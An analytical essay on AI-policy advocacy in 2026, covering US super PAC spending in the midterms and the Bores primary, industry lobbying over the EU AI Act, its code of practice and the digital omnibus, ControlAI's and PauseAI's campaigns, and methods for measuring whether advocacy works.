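*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reported the day after the election that the side supported by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by then. The super PACs had put $74.7 million into the losing campaigns and $28.3 million into the winning ones. White, in *Election results*, counts a race as competitive if forecasters rate it a toss-up or only leaning towards one party, which sensibly excludes safe seats.

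But those figures are very weak evidence about AI money. About $64 million of the $74.7 million was crypto money spent on the Ohio Senate race. Without Ohio, the losing side's total falls to less than $11 million, well below the winning side's. Two of the other defeats, in Texas and Wisconsin, also involved only crypto groups.

The defeats that did involve AI money involved three different groups. In four of them, the money came from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group. One of its advertisements in Kansas promoted AI and warned that politicians like Bernie Sanders would try to regulate it "for their benefit". In an Alabama House race, Public First had supported the eventual loser in his primary. Only the defeat in South Carolina involved Leading the Future. Americans for Financial Reform points out that Andreessen Horowitz and its executives fund both Fairshake and Leading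 the Future, which makes the crypto and AI industries' campaigns easy to confuse.

Results in competitive races can also make a network look less effective than it is. A super PAC may spend heavily on a race because its candidate is already in trouble, so a defeat there doesn't show that the money had no effect. For AI groups, the sample is tiny. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending up to late October had gone to contested general election races.

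### The Bores primary

The biggest fight was in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act, was running to replace Jerry Nadler. In November 2025 Leading the Future promised to stop him because of that bill, and to oppose other politicians who hindered the industry.

It spent about $8 million against Bores. Other super PACs spent more than $18 million on advertisements for him, including roughly $12 million from Public First's network, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. Later reports put Public First's share at about $15 million, perhaps because they included spending missing from Politico's June count.

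On 23 June, Bores finished second of five candidates. Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, won with 39% of the vote. Lasher was the favourite and had the help of a $10 million contribution from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026).

Leading the Future gained little from Bores's defeat. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, unlike Bores, wanted a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech, he told both AI companies that he wouldn't be taking his cues from either of them. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that it wouldn't be crazy to argue that Leading the Future should have supported Bores.

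Nathan Calvin of Encode, which supports the kind of law Bores wrote, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks, and that the backlash took him to within a few thousand votes of winning (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)). The attacks may have made Bores better known, but he also had months to campaign and $18 million of advertising supporting him.

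Carson called the result "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because it showed how much money the AI safety side could raise. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, replied that "you only need to spin when you don't succeed". Kovacevich has a point, because Public First's side spent more than twice as much as its opponents and still lost. Carson was also right about the fundraising, which mattered to politicians who wondered whether anybody would defend them.

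The two sides had already clashed on a smaller scale in Illinois in March. Think Big spent more than $1 million supporting Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman trying to return to the House, and another AI-funded group, the Jobs and Democracy PAC, spent about $1 million against him, Fortune (2026) reported. Jackson lost, and by the summer he was the only one of Leading the Future's first 28 candidates known to have lost a primary, according to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu.

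### Wiener, Rutinel and Graham

Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in the House with Public First's help. He had been a prominent state senator for years, and there is no public evidence of how much the $3 million helped him compared with his own record. But his victory shows that a politician can write the country's best-known AI safety bills, make enemies in the industry and still win higher office.

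Manny Rutinel's race in Colorado is stronger evidence that Public First's spending mattered. Rutinel, one of the legislators behind Colorado's AI law, made AI regulation central to his campaign and unseated a Republican, Gabe Evans, in a competitive district. Public First spent $600,000 against Evans. In the primary, a super PAC had spent another $977,000 supporting Rutinel, with funding from the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, whose main aim was to promote AI regulation. Sums of that size could decide a close House race, but Democrats unseated Republicans across the country in the same election.

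Leading the Future's worst defeat was in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. American Mission and a closely linked super PAC, Building the Future, spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, though some reports give about $4.1 million, possibly from earlier filings. Graham got 46.5% of the vote and lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Much of the money arrived in the final weeks, when a seat that had looked safe seemed to be in danger, so the result doesn't show that AI money hurt Graham. But the nickname suggests that Democrats saw a link with data centres as a weakness worth attacking.

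### Did the money frighten legislators?

Kovacevich thinks the networks were partly signaling to politicians. Leading the Future wanted legislators to believe that writing an AI bill without the industry's approval would bring an expensive attack, and Public First wanted them to believe they would get help if it did.

A legislator who fears an attack by Leading the Future may never introduce a bill, and nobody would know, so the laws passed despite the group don't prove that it deterred no one. But its threat depends on its money and its willingness to attack, and both declined in 2026. Soon after Bores's primary, a person familiar with the group's strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to attack anyone else on the same scale. It finished the year with just over $20 million, enough for two more campaigns like the one against him. A member of Congress could reasonably guess that they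 were unlikely to be one of the two targets.

Some of Leading the Future's donors also decided not to give again. Brockman had given $25 million and planned to give as much again, but he backed out after strong objections from OpenAI employees. Carson credits pressure from Public First's super PACs for OpenAI's growing distance from Leading the Future, but the employees' objections more directly explain Brockman's decision. This may be the clearest case in 2026 of AI company staff changing what a leader did. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he wouldn't give again. Sam Altman said that month that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

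Candidates who accept a network's help don't always adopt its views. Donalds endorsed state AI rules after Leading the Future advertised for him. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails and said AI could "destroy our kids".

Even so, the network may get what it wants by preserving enough goodwill to block a bill. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so supporters of a bill would have to win over at least four Republicans. Leading the Future doesn't need to frighten all of Congress if it can keep most Republican senators from defecting. Its attack on a Manhattan Democrat is weak evidence of whether it can do that.

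Groups that want AI safety rules now make threats too. In October, Guardrails Action warned politicians that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to such rules, according to *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026). Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, expects members of Congress to fear angry voters more than pro-AI spending. If he is right, such threats will work better than Leading the Future's because public opinion makes them believable.

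### What voters were angry about

Nazzaro and Frazin reported in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centres an important factor (23% said "crucial" and 33% said "major"). Two-thirds told NBC that AI would do society more harm than good. On the same day, local voters chose to limit data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, got a result that looks very different, with AI coming last at 1% when it asked what had driven people's votes (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But voters who name the cost of living as what decided their vote can still call AI a major factor when a pollster asks about it. CBS News' exit poll fits this explanation, because data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue (*Data centers were not winners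 in the 2026 elections*, 2026). Cygnal's respondents also put AI companies among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on.

AI could still have contributed to the Democrats' victory. In an exit poll commissioned by Climate Power, an advocacy group, they had a 21-point advantage on data centres among voters in battleground areas (NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026)). The group's president had already told reporters that winning candidates saw data centres as a huge opportunity, so the group had a public position to defend.

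Independent survey researchers reached a similar conclusion in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. In August they surveyed 1,000 American adults and found that 65% opposed data centres in their own communities. Of these, 48% planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25% for the Republican. Opposition was still associated with support for Democrats after the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographics.

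That is better evidence than comparing the raw figures, but the direction of cause is uncertain. Some people may have turned against Republicans because of data centres, while others who already disliked Trump may have turned against data centres because he promoted them. The survey also measured how people in August planned to vote, not how they voted.

Stan cites Fortune's count of the closest races, in which most Republicans lost whether Leading the Future or Public First supported them. This suggests that the national swing mattered more than any candidate's position on AI. If voters had been carefully choosing the candidates who would regulate AI, Public First's Republicans should have done better. But voters may not have known where those candidates stood, and may have blamed the whole party for Trump's support of the industry.

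The results are an even weaker mandate for rules on frontier models. When asked why they opposed data centres, 28% of respondents in the August survey mentioned environmental damage and 13% expressed distrust of AI or its makers. A new member of Congress could satisfy many of these voters by protecting their water supply and keeping their electricity bills down, while doing nothing about loss of control over AI.

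### The fight over committee chairs

More than 50 advocacy groups tried to turn the result into power over legislation. On the Thursday after the election, they asked the Democratic leaders, Chuck Schumer and Hakeem Jeffries, to keep allies of the technology companies from chairing the committees that handle AI. Demand Progress, ARI, Encode and the Tech Oversight Project organised the letter. Bolden, in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*, describes three conditions that a chair would have to meet:

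- Support mandatory safeguards instead of voluntary promises.
- Oppose federal preemption of stronger state laws.
- Refuse money from technology super PACs such as Leading the Future.

The first two resemble demands in the September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation. The third replaced the demand for independent evaluation, at least in Bolden's summary. More than twice as many groups signed, perhaps because people can object to a company's political spending without knowing how to test a model.

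The condition about money is also the hardest to apply fairly. A candidate has no control over a super PAC and can disown its help but can't return it. If the rule covered every network backed by AI company money, it would count against Foushee, who received more than $1.6 million in support from a Public First PAC. ARI's president was leading Public First when ARI helped organise the letter, so ARI's opponents can easily accuse it of hypocrisy.

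Ten other allies, including Guardrails Action, the progressive group Indivisible and the American Federation of Teachers, asked Democrats to investigate the chipmaker Nvidia's relationship with the Trump administration, according to Common Dreams' *Diverse Coalition Pushes Democrats to Aggressively Probe Nvidia, Trump, and Lutnick*. A committee chair could start that work in January without Republican votes in the Senate or Trump's signature.

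AI also came up in the Democrats' leadership contest. Before endorsing anyone, Hickenlooper asked Schumer and his rival, Chris Van Hollen, for a plan to regulate AI from their first day in charge. He wanted independent evaluation and rules to hold companies accountable, and suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without human control. He also proposed a select committee on AI. Van Hollen liked the idea, but other senior Democrats were non-committal, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Schumer's spokeswoman promised "comprehensive legislation".

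Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as their leader on 1 December, according to WSOC-TV's *A civil rights coalition asks the new Congress to prioritize its causes*. It wasn't yet clear whether he would apply the groups' conditions. Ted Cruz, who will lose the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed a separate AI committee but said he hoped both parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk.

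## How are roles divided in the European Union and Britain?

Technology companies in Europe spend their political money mostly on lobbying, and there is nothing quite like Leading the Future there. Campaigners compete with the companies for meetings and over the wording of particular clauses. In the European Union, companies usually had better access than campaigners but did not always get the text they wanted. In Britain, ControlAI won the public support of more than a hundred legislators, but the government still had no frontier AI bill in September 2026.

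The European Commission proposes EU laws. The European Parliament, whose members are called MEPs, and the Council, which represents national governments, each decide what changes they want. The three institutions then negotiate a final text in private talks known as trilogues.

### Whether to regulate general-purpose models

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated AI mainly by its use, with strict duties for high-risk uses such as hiring. General-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT, have no single use. An early Council draft, quoted in *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, would have treated such systems as having no "intended purpose", keeping most of them outside the strict duties.

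In March 2023, Parliament's lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed instead that systems that write complex text without human oversight should automatically count as high-risk. MEPs reported 67 meetings about AI that month, more than in any other month that Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) covers. By June, Parliament had settled on lighter duties for "foundation models", whose developers would have to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy.

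Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks corporate lobbying, thinks the meetings worked. They may have, but the conservative MEP Axel Voss had also objected that the March proposal would cover many activities that weren't risky.

Companies had more access than anyone else. Senior Commission officials reported 97 meetings on AI in 2023: 84 with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Industry had 185 of the 277 meetings that MEPs registered. Some imbalance is natural, because companies know the technology and the rules would apply to them. But the figures don't measure how much the meetings changed anyone's mind.

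The companies' written requests are better evidence, because they can be compared with the law. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained several from the Swedish government through freedom of information requests. Microsoft wanted to remove references to independent experts and to exempt models that were not on the market. Google wanted negotiators to reject a special tier for the most advanced models. Meta sent governments a 134-page table with its own wording beside the three institutions' wording, which few campaign groups would have the staff to produce.

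Digital-rights and safety groups quarreled over the pause letter, but both wanted regulation to cover AI broadly. Timnit Gebru and other critics of AI's present harms joined an AI Now Institute policy brief arguing that general-purpose AI must not be exempt. The Future of Life Institute (2023) wanted the definition of general-purpose AI to include foundation models, and it published recommendations that covered outside assessment of AI systems.

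National governments posed the greatest threat to these demands. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for foundation models, initially without sanctions, Euractiv (2023) reported. France hoped its start-up Mistral would produce a European rival to ChatGPT, and Germany had its own start-up, Aleph Alpha. The governments' best argument was that heavy regulatory obligations would hurt these young companies more than large American ones.

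The Future of Life Institute compared the proposal with the other drafts and found that it had the fewest provisions on foundation models. AI experts warned the German government that dropping them from the Act would be a historic failure. Parliament's negotiators had already walked out of one meeting over the three governments' resistance.

Negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December after 36 hours of talks, and Parliament approved it the following March by 523 votes to 46 (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*). The Act set binding requirements for general-purpose models and stricter ones for those that pose a "systemic risk". Google therefore failed to remove the top tier, and the three governments failed to replace the law with self-regulation. Microsoft seems to have had more success on independent experts, since safety researchers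 were still asking for mandatory outside checks in 2025.

Parliament's power to refuse a deal probably did more to save the duties than any campaign. But the campaigners gave Parliament's negotiators evidence of expert support and a detailed comparison of the texts.

### The code of practice

Legislators added general-purpose AI to the EU's AI Act late and left its rules vague. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that they relied on a code of practice to fill in the details because the usual technical standards bodies would have taken too long. The code is voluntary and describes how companies can comply with the Act.

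Thirteen experts appointed by the Commission drafted the code from September 2024, and about 1,000 participants could comment, Euronews (2025) reported. Access Now, the Future of Life Institute and Mozilla all applied to take part, according to Coulter. The formal process was unusually open, and Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered the developers.

The developers had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting groups. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that about 350 other organisations could not attend. In their own meetings, those organisations had to submit questions in advance and vote on which ones officials should answer, and they couldn't unmute themselves or type comments. Civil society got a dedicated workshop only after the third draft, when officials said they could make only minor changes.

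Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, add that the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the process. This access can be defended on practical grounds, because a voluntary code achieves little if the main developers refuse to sign it. But their freedom to refuse also gave them bargaining power that no campaign group had.

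The clearest sign of company influence is the change in how the drafts treated discrimination. The second draft divided risks into those that developers had to assess, such as loss of human oversight, and those they could choose to consider. Google and Microsoft both asked, in identical words, to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to the optional list, and the third draft moved it. The drafters may have had their own legal reasons, but the match between the companies' request and the change is much stronger evidence of influence than a count of meetings.

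The third draft also weakened the copyright rules. It required developers only to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain adequate information about data sets from third parties, instead of carrying out "copyright due diligence" on them. A person at an AI governance non-profit told the researchers that companies had also resisted outside evaluation, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

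Safety organisations had wanted more from the code. According to Pulse Z, a coalition that included the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked for mandatory independent checks, more time to examine risky systems before release, thresholds beyond which a model would be too dangerous to use, and a way to handle unforeseen risks. But loss of human oversight stayed on the code's mandatory list, while discrimination moved off it. A digital-rights group could reasonably feel that it had helped to win the AI Act and then lost more in the code than its safety allies did.

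In March 2025 a group of MEPs, including some who had helped write the Act, told the Commission that drafts of the code were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" the law, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). They feared that the EU would give way to American companies and the Trump administration (Fortune, 2025). The following month, the US mission to the EU also sent a letter opposing the code.

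Campaigners also disputed the independence of the consultants who supported the drafting. One of them, Wavestone, had helped Microsoft deploy its AI assistant in France. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reports that campaign groups complained to the European Ombudsman. A professor of public management told Corporate Europe Observatory that such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest. People involved in the process said the consultants mainly organised meetings and handled participants' comments, though summarising thousands of comments can affect which ones the drafters notice.

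Campaigners had to decide whether to stay in a process that gave them unequal access. Reporters Without Borders left. Others stayed because they feared the code would become even weaker without them, though one participant worried that their presence let officials "rubber stamp" it. Both choices made some sense, because leaving let a group criticise the process more freely and staying let it keep arguing over the text. But the departure of Reporters Without Borders could have put pressure on the Commission only if officials cared about losing the group's approval, and they needed the companies' signatures more.

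The Commission published the final code in July 2025, about two months late, and Meta refused to sign. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) found civil society divided, with some groups objecting to the companies' influence and others praising the inclusive process but not its speed. It suggests the code could still help shape AI governance around the world. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that developers keep considerable discretion over how they comply, which makes it harder for outsiders to say that a developer has broken the rules.

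### The omnibus and the delay

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of changes to several digital laws. It would postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to EU Deregulation Alert's *Omnibus Feedback Closes*. The Commission pointed out that the technical standards were unfinished. This is a serious argument, because a company can't easily build a system to meet a standard that hasn't been written.

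Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) compared the Commission's proposal with the industry's requests. The trade groups CCIA and DigitalEurope had asked for a delay until at least 12 months after standards or guidance were ready. DigitalEurope and another trade group, Dot Europe, had also objected to a rule about systems on the high-risk list. If a company decided that its system wasn't really high-risk, the rule required the company to enter it in a public database. The Commission proposed to delete the rule. Without it, outsiders would find it hard to learn which companies had exempted themselves.

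In *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry?*, The Good Lobby (2026) says that of the eight Digital Omnibus changes it examined, seven closely match industry positions. The campaigners chose the eight, so the figure may not represent the whole package. They also found that insurers, not technology companies, seemed to have driven one of the changes. Apple, TikTok, DigitalEurope and several others rejected the campaigners' claims in replies collected by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

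The Good Lobby complains that the Commission skipped the usual consultation and impact assessment, although the public could comment on the finished proposal until 29 January 2026. Companies also lobbied Parliament. Meta had met MEPs from three right-wing and far-right groups 38 times since the 2024 election, up from once in the whole previous term. Those groups supported the omnibus, while the Social Democrats called it unacceptable.

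The delay mattered most to digital-rights groups, because it postponed protections against discrimination in areas such as hiring and education. The duties on general-purpose models, which mattered more to safety organisations, had applied since August 2025. National governments were more interested in protecting their manufacturers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, from the Future of Life Institute, reported that one round of talks collapsed over machinery and medical devices.

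The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It also banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026. Companies got a long delay, but the dates are fixed rather than tied to the standards, as the trade groups had wanted. A deadline tied to the standards could have slipped again.

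| Decision | Digital-rights groups | Safety organisations | Companies | Governments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, 2023 | Broad coverage of general-purpose AI | Broad coverage, outside assessment | Narrow coverage, no independent experts | France, Germany and Italy wanted codes without initial sanctions | Binding duties, with details left to a code |
| Code of practice, 2025 | Mandatory protection of fundamental rights | Independent checks, danger thresholds | Optional checks for discrimination, weaker copyright rules | United States opposed the code | Third draft granted both company requests |
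| Omnibus, 2026 | No rollback | Unconfirmed | Delay, no registration | Disagreed with Parliament over machinery and medical devices | Delay to December 2027 and August 2028 |

### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI began briefing British legislators one by one in autumn 2024. According to its *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, two staff members usually met a legislator, explained the risk of extinction from superintelligence and asked them to publicly support a campaign statement. Of the first 140 briefings, 126 were with legislators and 14 only with their staff. About 42% were with members of the House of Commons (MPs), 35% with members of the House of Lords, and the rest with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

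The group asks for a public statement to create common knowledge, meaning that legislators know about the danger and know that their colleagues know too. An MP who is privately worried may keep quiet for fear of looking eccentric. This is less likely when the list of supporters includes a former AI minister, Viscount Camrose.

By ControlAI's count, 125 legislators had signed by 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. That is a high success rate, although legislators who agree to a meeting are probably more sympathetic than average. Of the 125, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so only about 7% of the 650 MPs had signed.

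The statement's signatories ask for less than ControlAI does. They say superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and they urge the government to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems" (ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*), but they don't call for an international ban. ControlAI is therefore using a moderate request to gather support for a radical cause, and a signature is weak evidence of how a legislator would vote on a ban.

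ControlAI also briefed the Prime Minister's office and gave it a full draft bill. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026, and a cross-party amendment followed in the Commons. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) says the group's work led to the debates, which is plausible given how many peers it had met. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that in July Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP now in the Lords, was leading a push with ControlAI to have AI officially recognized as a security threat.

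ControlAI had won attention in Parliament but had not persuaded the government to introduce a bill or change its legislative plans. The UK Government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 listed no legislation on frontier AI. A week later, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Ministers were now under pressure on human rights grounds as well as security grounds.

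### PauseAI and the missing voters

PauseAI thinks briefings fail because legislators agree and then hear nothing from their voters. Its main example comes from its February 2026 conference at the European Parliament, which eight MEPs attended. In one account, PauseAI says an MEP agreed with the group but could not act without public support. Elsewhere it names her as Saskia Bricmont and makes the weaker claim that she asked for more public support. Politicians also sometimes blame a lack of public pressure as a polite way to refuse. The story comes from a fundraising appeal, but the problem it describes is real.

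To create that pressure, PauseAI gives supporters a tool for sending their representatives personalised emails in under a minute. A campaign around an AI summit in India produced thousands of emails to politicians in 14 countries. PauseAI's German group has also briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, the national parliament, so the organisation plays both roles.

Thousands of emails spread across 14 countries may amount to only a few per politician. One petition on superintelligence to the UK Parliament had 63 signatures at one count, far short of the 10,000 it needed for a government reply. That count is weak evidence of public opinion, since people may never have heard of the petition, but it shows that much organising remains to be done.

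The conference also showed that politicians may take up a different part of the message. PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence* reports that Benifei suggested extending the code of practice to restrict development beyond certain capability thresholds. It says he also warned about jobs, and that other speakers raised inequality and autonomous weapons. An MEP who hears from voters mainly about work has a good reason to talk about extinction and jobs together.

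### Which roles suit which political system?

Individual legislators have more freedom in the United States than in Britain. A US senator can build a coalition for a bill against the wishes of party leaders. The British government normally commands a majority in the Commons and controls most of its time, so an MP can rarely get a law passed without ministers' help. Briefing MPs is therefore useful mainly as a way to persuade ministers. Persuading a committee chair, a minister's adviser or the Prime Minister's office may matter more than collecting another 20 signatures.

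PauseAI's emails also work better in some chambers than in others. Members of the Lords have no constituents, so a good briefing is a better way to reach them. MEPs face elections, but under proportional systems their place on a party's list often matters more than their personal vote. Campaigners in Brussels may therefore achieve more by pressing parties than individual MEPs. They also need allies in national capitals, as the 2023 fight with France, Germany and Italy showed, and PauseAI, as a federation of national groups, is well placed to provide them.

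British law limits how much outside groups can spend to influence an election, so an MP who signs ControlAI's statement doesn't have to fear an $8 million advertising campaign like the one against Alex Bores. This makes signatures easier to get, but weaker evidence of commitment. The limits also leave little for a British version of Public First to do. In the EU, the industry spends money on lobbying instead. By the campaigners' count, the digital industry's annual budget for lobbying EU institutions on all subjects rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025.

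Formal consultations let European groups contribute to policymaking without knowing a legislator. The Commission's 2020 consultation on how to regulate AI drew 1,216 contributions, according to *AI Regulation in the European Union* (2023), which describes this early stage as usually the most intense for lobbying. But some of the most important changes to the AI Act's rules came much later, in the trilogues, the code and the omnibus, so a group that only responds to the consultation will miss the chance to influence them.

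The most neglected role in Europe may be helping to write technical standards, which will determine much of what the duties for high-risk AI systems mean in practice. Companies can send paid experts to the committees that write them. One participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that this work takes hours every week, more than most campaign groups can spare, and that consultants on the committees don't have to say who their clients are. A safety or digital-rights group might influence more of the final rules by paying two or three engineers to attend for several years than by publishing another open letter.

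## How can anyone tell whether a division of roles worked?

A safety group could pay engineers to sit on a European standards committee for years and still struggle to prove that they had changed a standard. It is even harder to show that two groups with different roles achieved more together than they would have separately, because nobody can see what would have happened if one had stayed away. No published study seems to have measured this joint effect for AI, but researchers can test smaller claims, such as whether a briefing led to an amendment or whether phone calls change votes.

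### Tracing a decision

In process tracing, a researcher lists the steps between a tactic and a decision, looks for evidence of each one and asks what else could explain it. ControlAI's British campaign suits this method because much of it happened in public. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* describes the intended steps as outreach, a briefing, a signature, a public statement and action in Parliament.

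On 18 March 2026, MPs from several parties proposed NC12, an amendment to a government bill on cyber security. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Alex Sobel, the MP who drafted it, supported ControlAI's campaign, and ControlAI contributed to the text. This is decent evidence that ControlAI influenced the wording. To show that there would have been no amendment without ControlAI, a researcher would need to know when Sobel first had the idea. A draft that predated his contact with the group would badly weaken that claim, while an email asking the group for a draft would strengthen it. When lgonza wrote, the Commons had not yet considered the amendment, so it had not become law.

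A researcher who starts from one group's diary will probably overrate that group's influence. It helps to also start from the decision and list everyone who tried to influence it. By lgonza's count, ministers had at least 530 documented meetings about AI with the industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Anyone tracing the influences on a minister's decision would therefore have many besides ControlAI to rule out.

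Comparing texts is a more limited method, and it works best when a group asked for unusual wording before that wording appeared in the text. The identical requests from Google and Microsoft about the EU's code of practice are useful evidence for this reason. Successive versions of the state bills also show what their sponsors gave up. But a match between texts doesn't show why officials accepted the wording. The method also favours insiders in assigning credit, because a protest that frightened a legislator into negotiating would add no wording to the bill.

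Interviews can fill that gap, but legislators have reasons to flatter whoever is asking. *Writing Your Representatives*, a forum post about contacting legislators, describes a survey in which senior congressional staff said they gave more weight to individual messages from constituents than to lobbyists. Lobbyists told the post's author the opposite. An interviewer will learn more by asking an official what they changed, when, and whom they had spoken to beforehand, then asking someone on the losing side the same questions.

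### Experiments on legislators

Experiments provide the missing comparison by randomly choosing who is exposed to a tactic. 50CAN's *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023) argues that experiments can answer "concrete, tactical questions" but can't settle every debate among advocates.

Two experiments on messages from constituents found large effects. In New Hampshire, legislators who received an average of three emails about a bill were 20 percentage points more likely to vote for it. In Michigan, phone calls raised support by 12 points, with no sign that 65 calls worked better than 22. Each experiment covered only one bill, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, and a member of Congress receives far more messages than a state legislator, so a few more would be easier to overlook.

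*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments conducted with three professional lobbyists in two state legislatures. In the first, an advocate for veterans briefed some legislators in person, while a legislative staffer gave others the same information. Legislators publicly sponsored 13.5% of the bills the advocate briefed them on, compared with 16.3% when nobody briefed them and 26.7% when the staffer did. Much of the staffer's advantage came from a chance difference in which bills he covered. Adjusting for this reduced his advantage to about four points, and the advocate still had no detectable effect.

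In the other three experiments, lobbyists for colleges emailed legislators and asked for supportive tweets. Almost none of the legislators tweeted, whether or not they had received the lobbyist's research, and in the last experiment none did. These results are weak evidence about lobbyists who spend years getting to know an official. The experiments also left out some of the most powerful legislators. In one, Camp and colleagues excluded party leaders because the lobbyist couldn't risk assigning them at random. Much of the bargaining over state AI bills involved governors, and because each state has only one, researchers can't compare randomly assigned groups of governors within a state.

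Even a legislator's vote may not change what happens to a bill. Butler and Miller (2022), in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement*, note that few studies connect lobbying with bill outcomes, partly because few legislatures record which groups took a position on each bill. The radical flank experiments provide even less direct evidence about legislation, since they measured what ordinary people thought of a group.

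Researchers can use polls before and after an event to study a real campaign, but they need some way to separate its effects from those of other news, such as the UN climate summit that coincided with Just Stop Oil's motorway protests. Social Change Lab could at least try to do this, because it had surveyed the same people twice and asked what they knew about the protesters.

### What evaluators and funders have estimated

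AI safety has no equivalent of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that publishes detailed estimates of how much good a donation to a global health charity does. When Trazzi (2025) asked in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell* whether anyone had published such estimates for AI safety, one person replied that evaluators would have to make up some inputs, and that changing them would radically change the results. Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at the funder Open Philanthropy, added that estimates go out of date quickly. For example, a group that works with one political party may become much less effective after an election. Austin Chen of the funding platform Manifund thought that large funders had little incentive to publish their analyses, and that people in a small field disliked criticising each other in public.

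People who have tried to measure the impact of AI safety work have found it hard. *GiveWell for AI Safety* describes about 20 hours of work that left its author unsure how to rank even six organisations seeking donations, most of them small. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers*, Abramovitch and Chen began with videos because they were easier to measure than policy work. According to *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos*, they multiplied the minutes people watched by scores for the quality of the audience, the accuracy of the message and how well it fitted the cause.

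Scores like these can affect the result more than the data do. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, thought an hour spent watching one of its videos might be worth anywhere from a third to a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. The video's estimated value could therefore vary a hundredfold with no change in its audience. Another forum post, *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, includes advice that some political donations seem "5x as impactful" as donations to the best advocacy groups, with no calculation to support it.

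lgonza's evaluation of ControlAI has the advantage of a comparison. It sets the group's 125 signatures in 16 months beside eight other British campaigns and finds ControlAI at or near the top for speed, with about three staff briefing politicians. lgonza and a co-author belong to a community that works with ControlAI, which they disclose, and ControlAI could comment on their draft.

The ranking also depends on which signatories one counts. About 46 of ControlAI's were MPs, or roughly 35 a year. That is about the same rate as Zero Hour, a climate campaign that won the support of 192 MPs in about five and a half years. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in a single year. ControlAI's record is still impressive because its cause was much less familiar than the other two. But these counts don't measure whether the signatures changed government policy.

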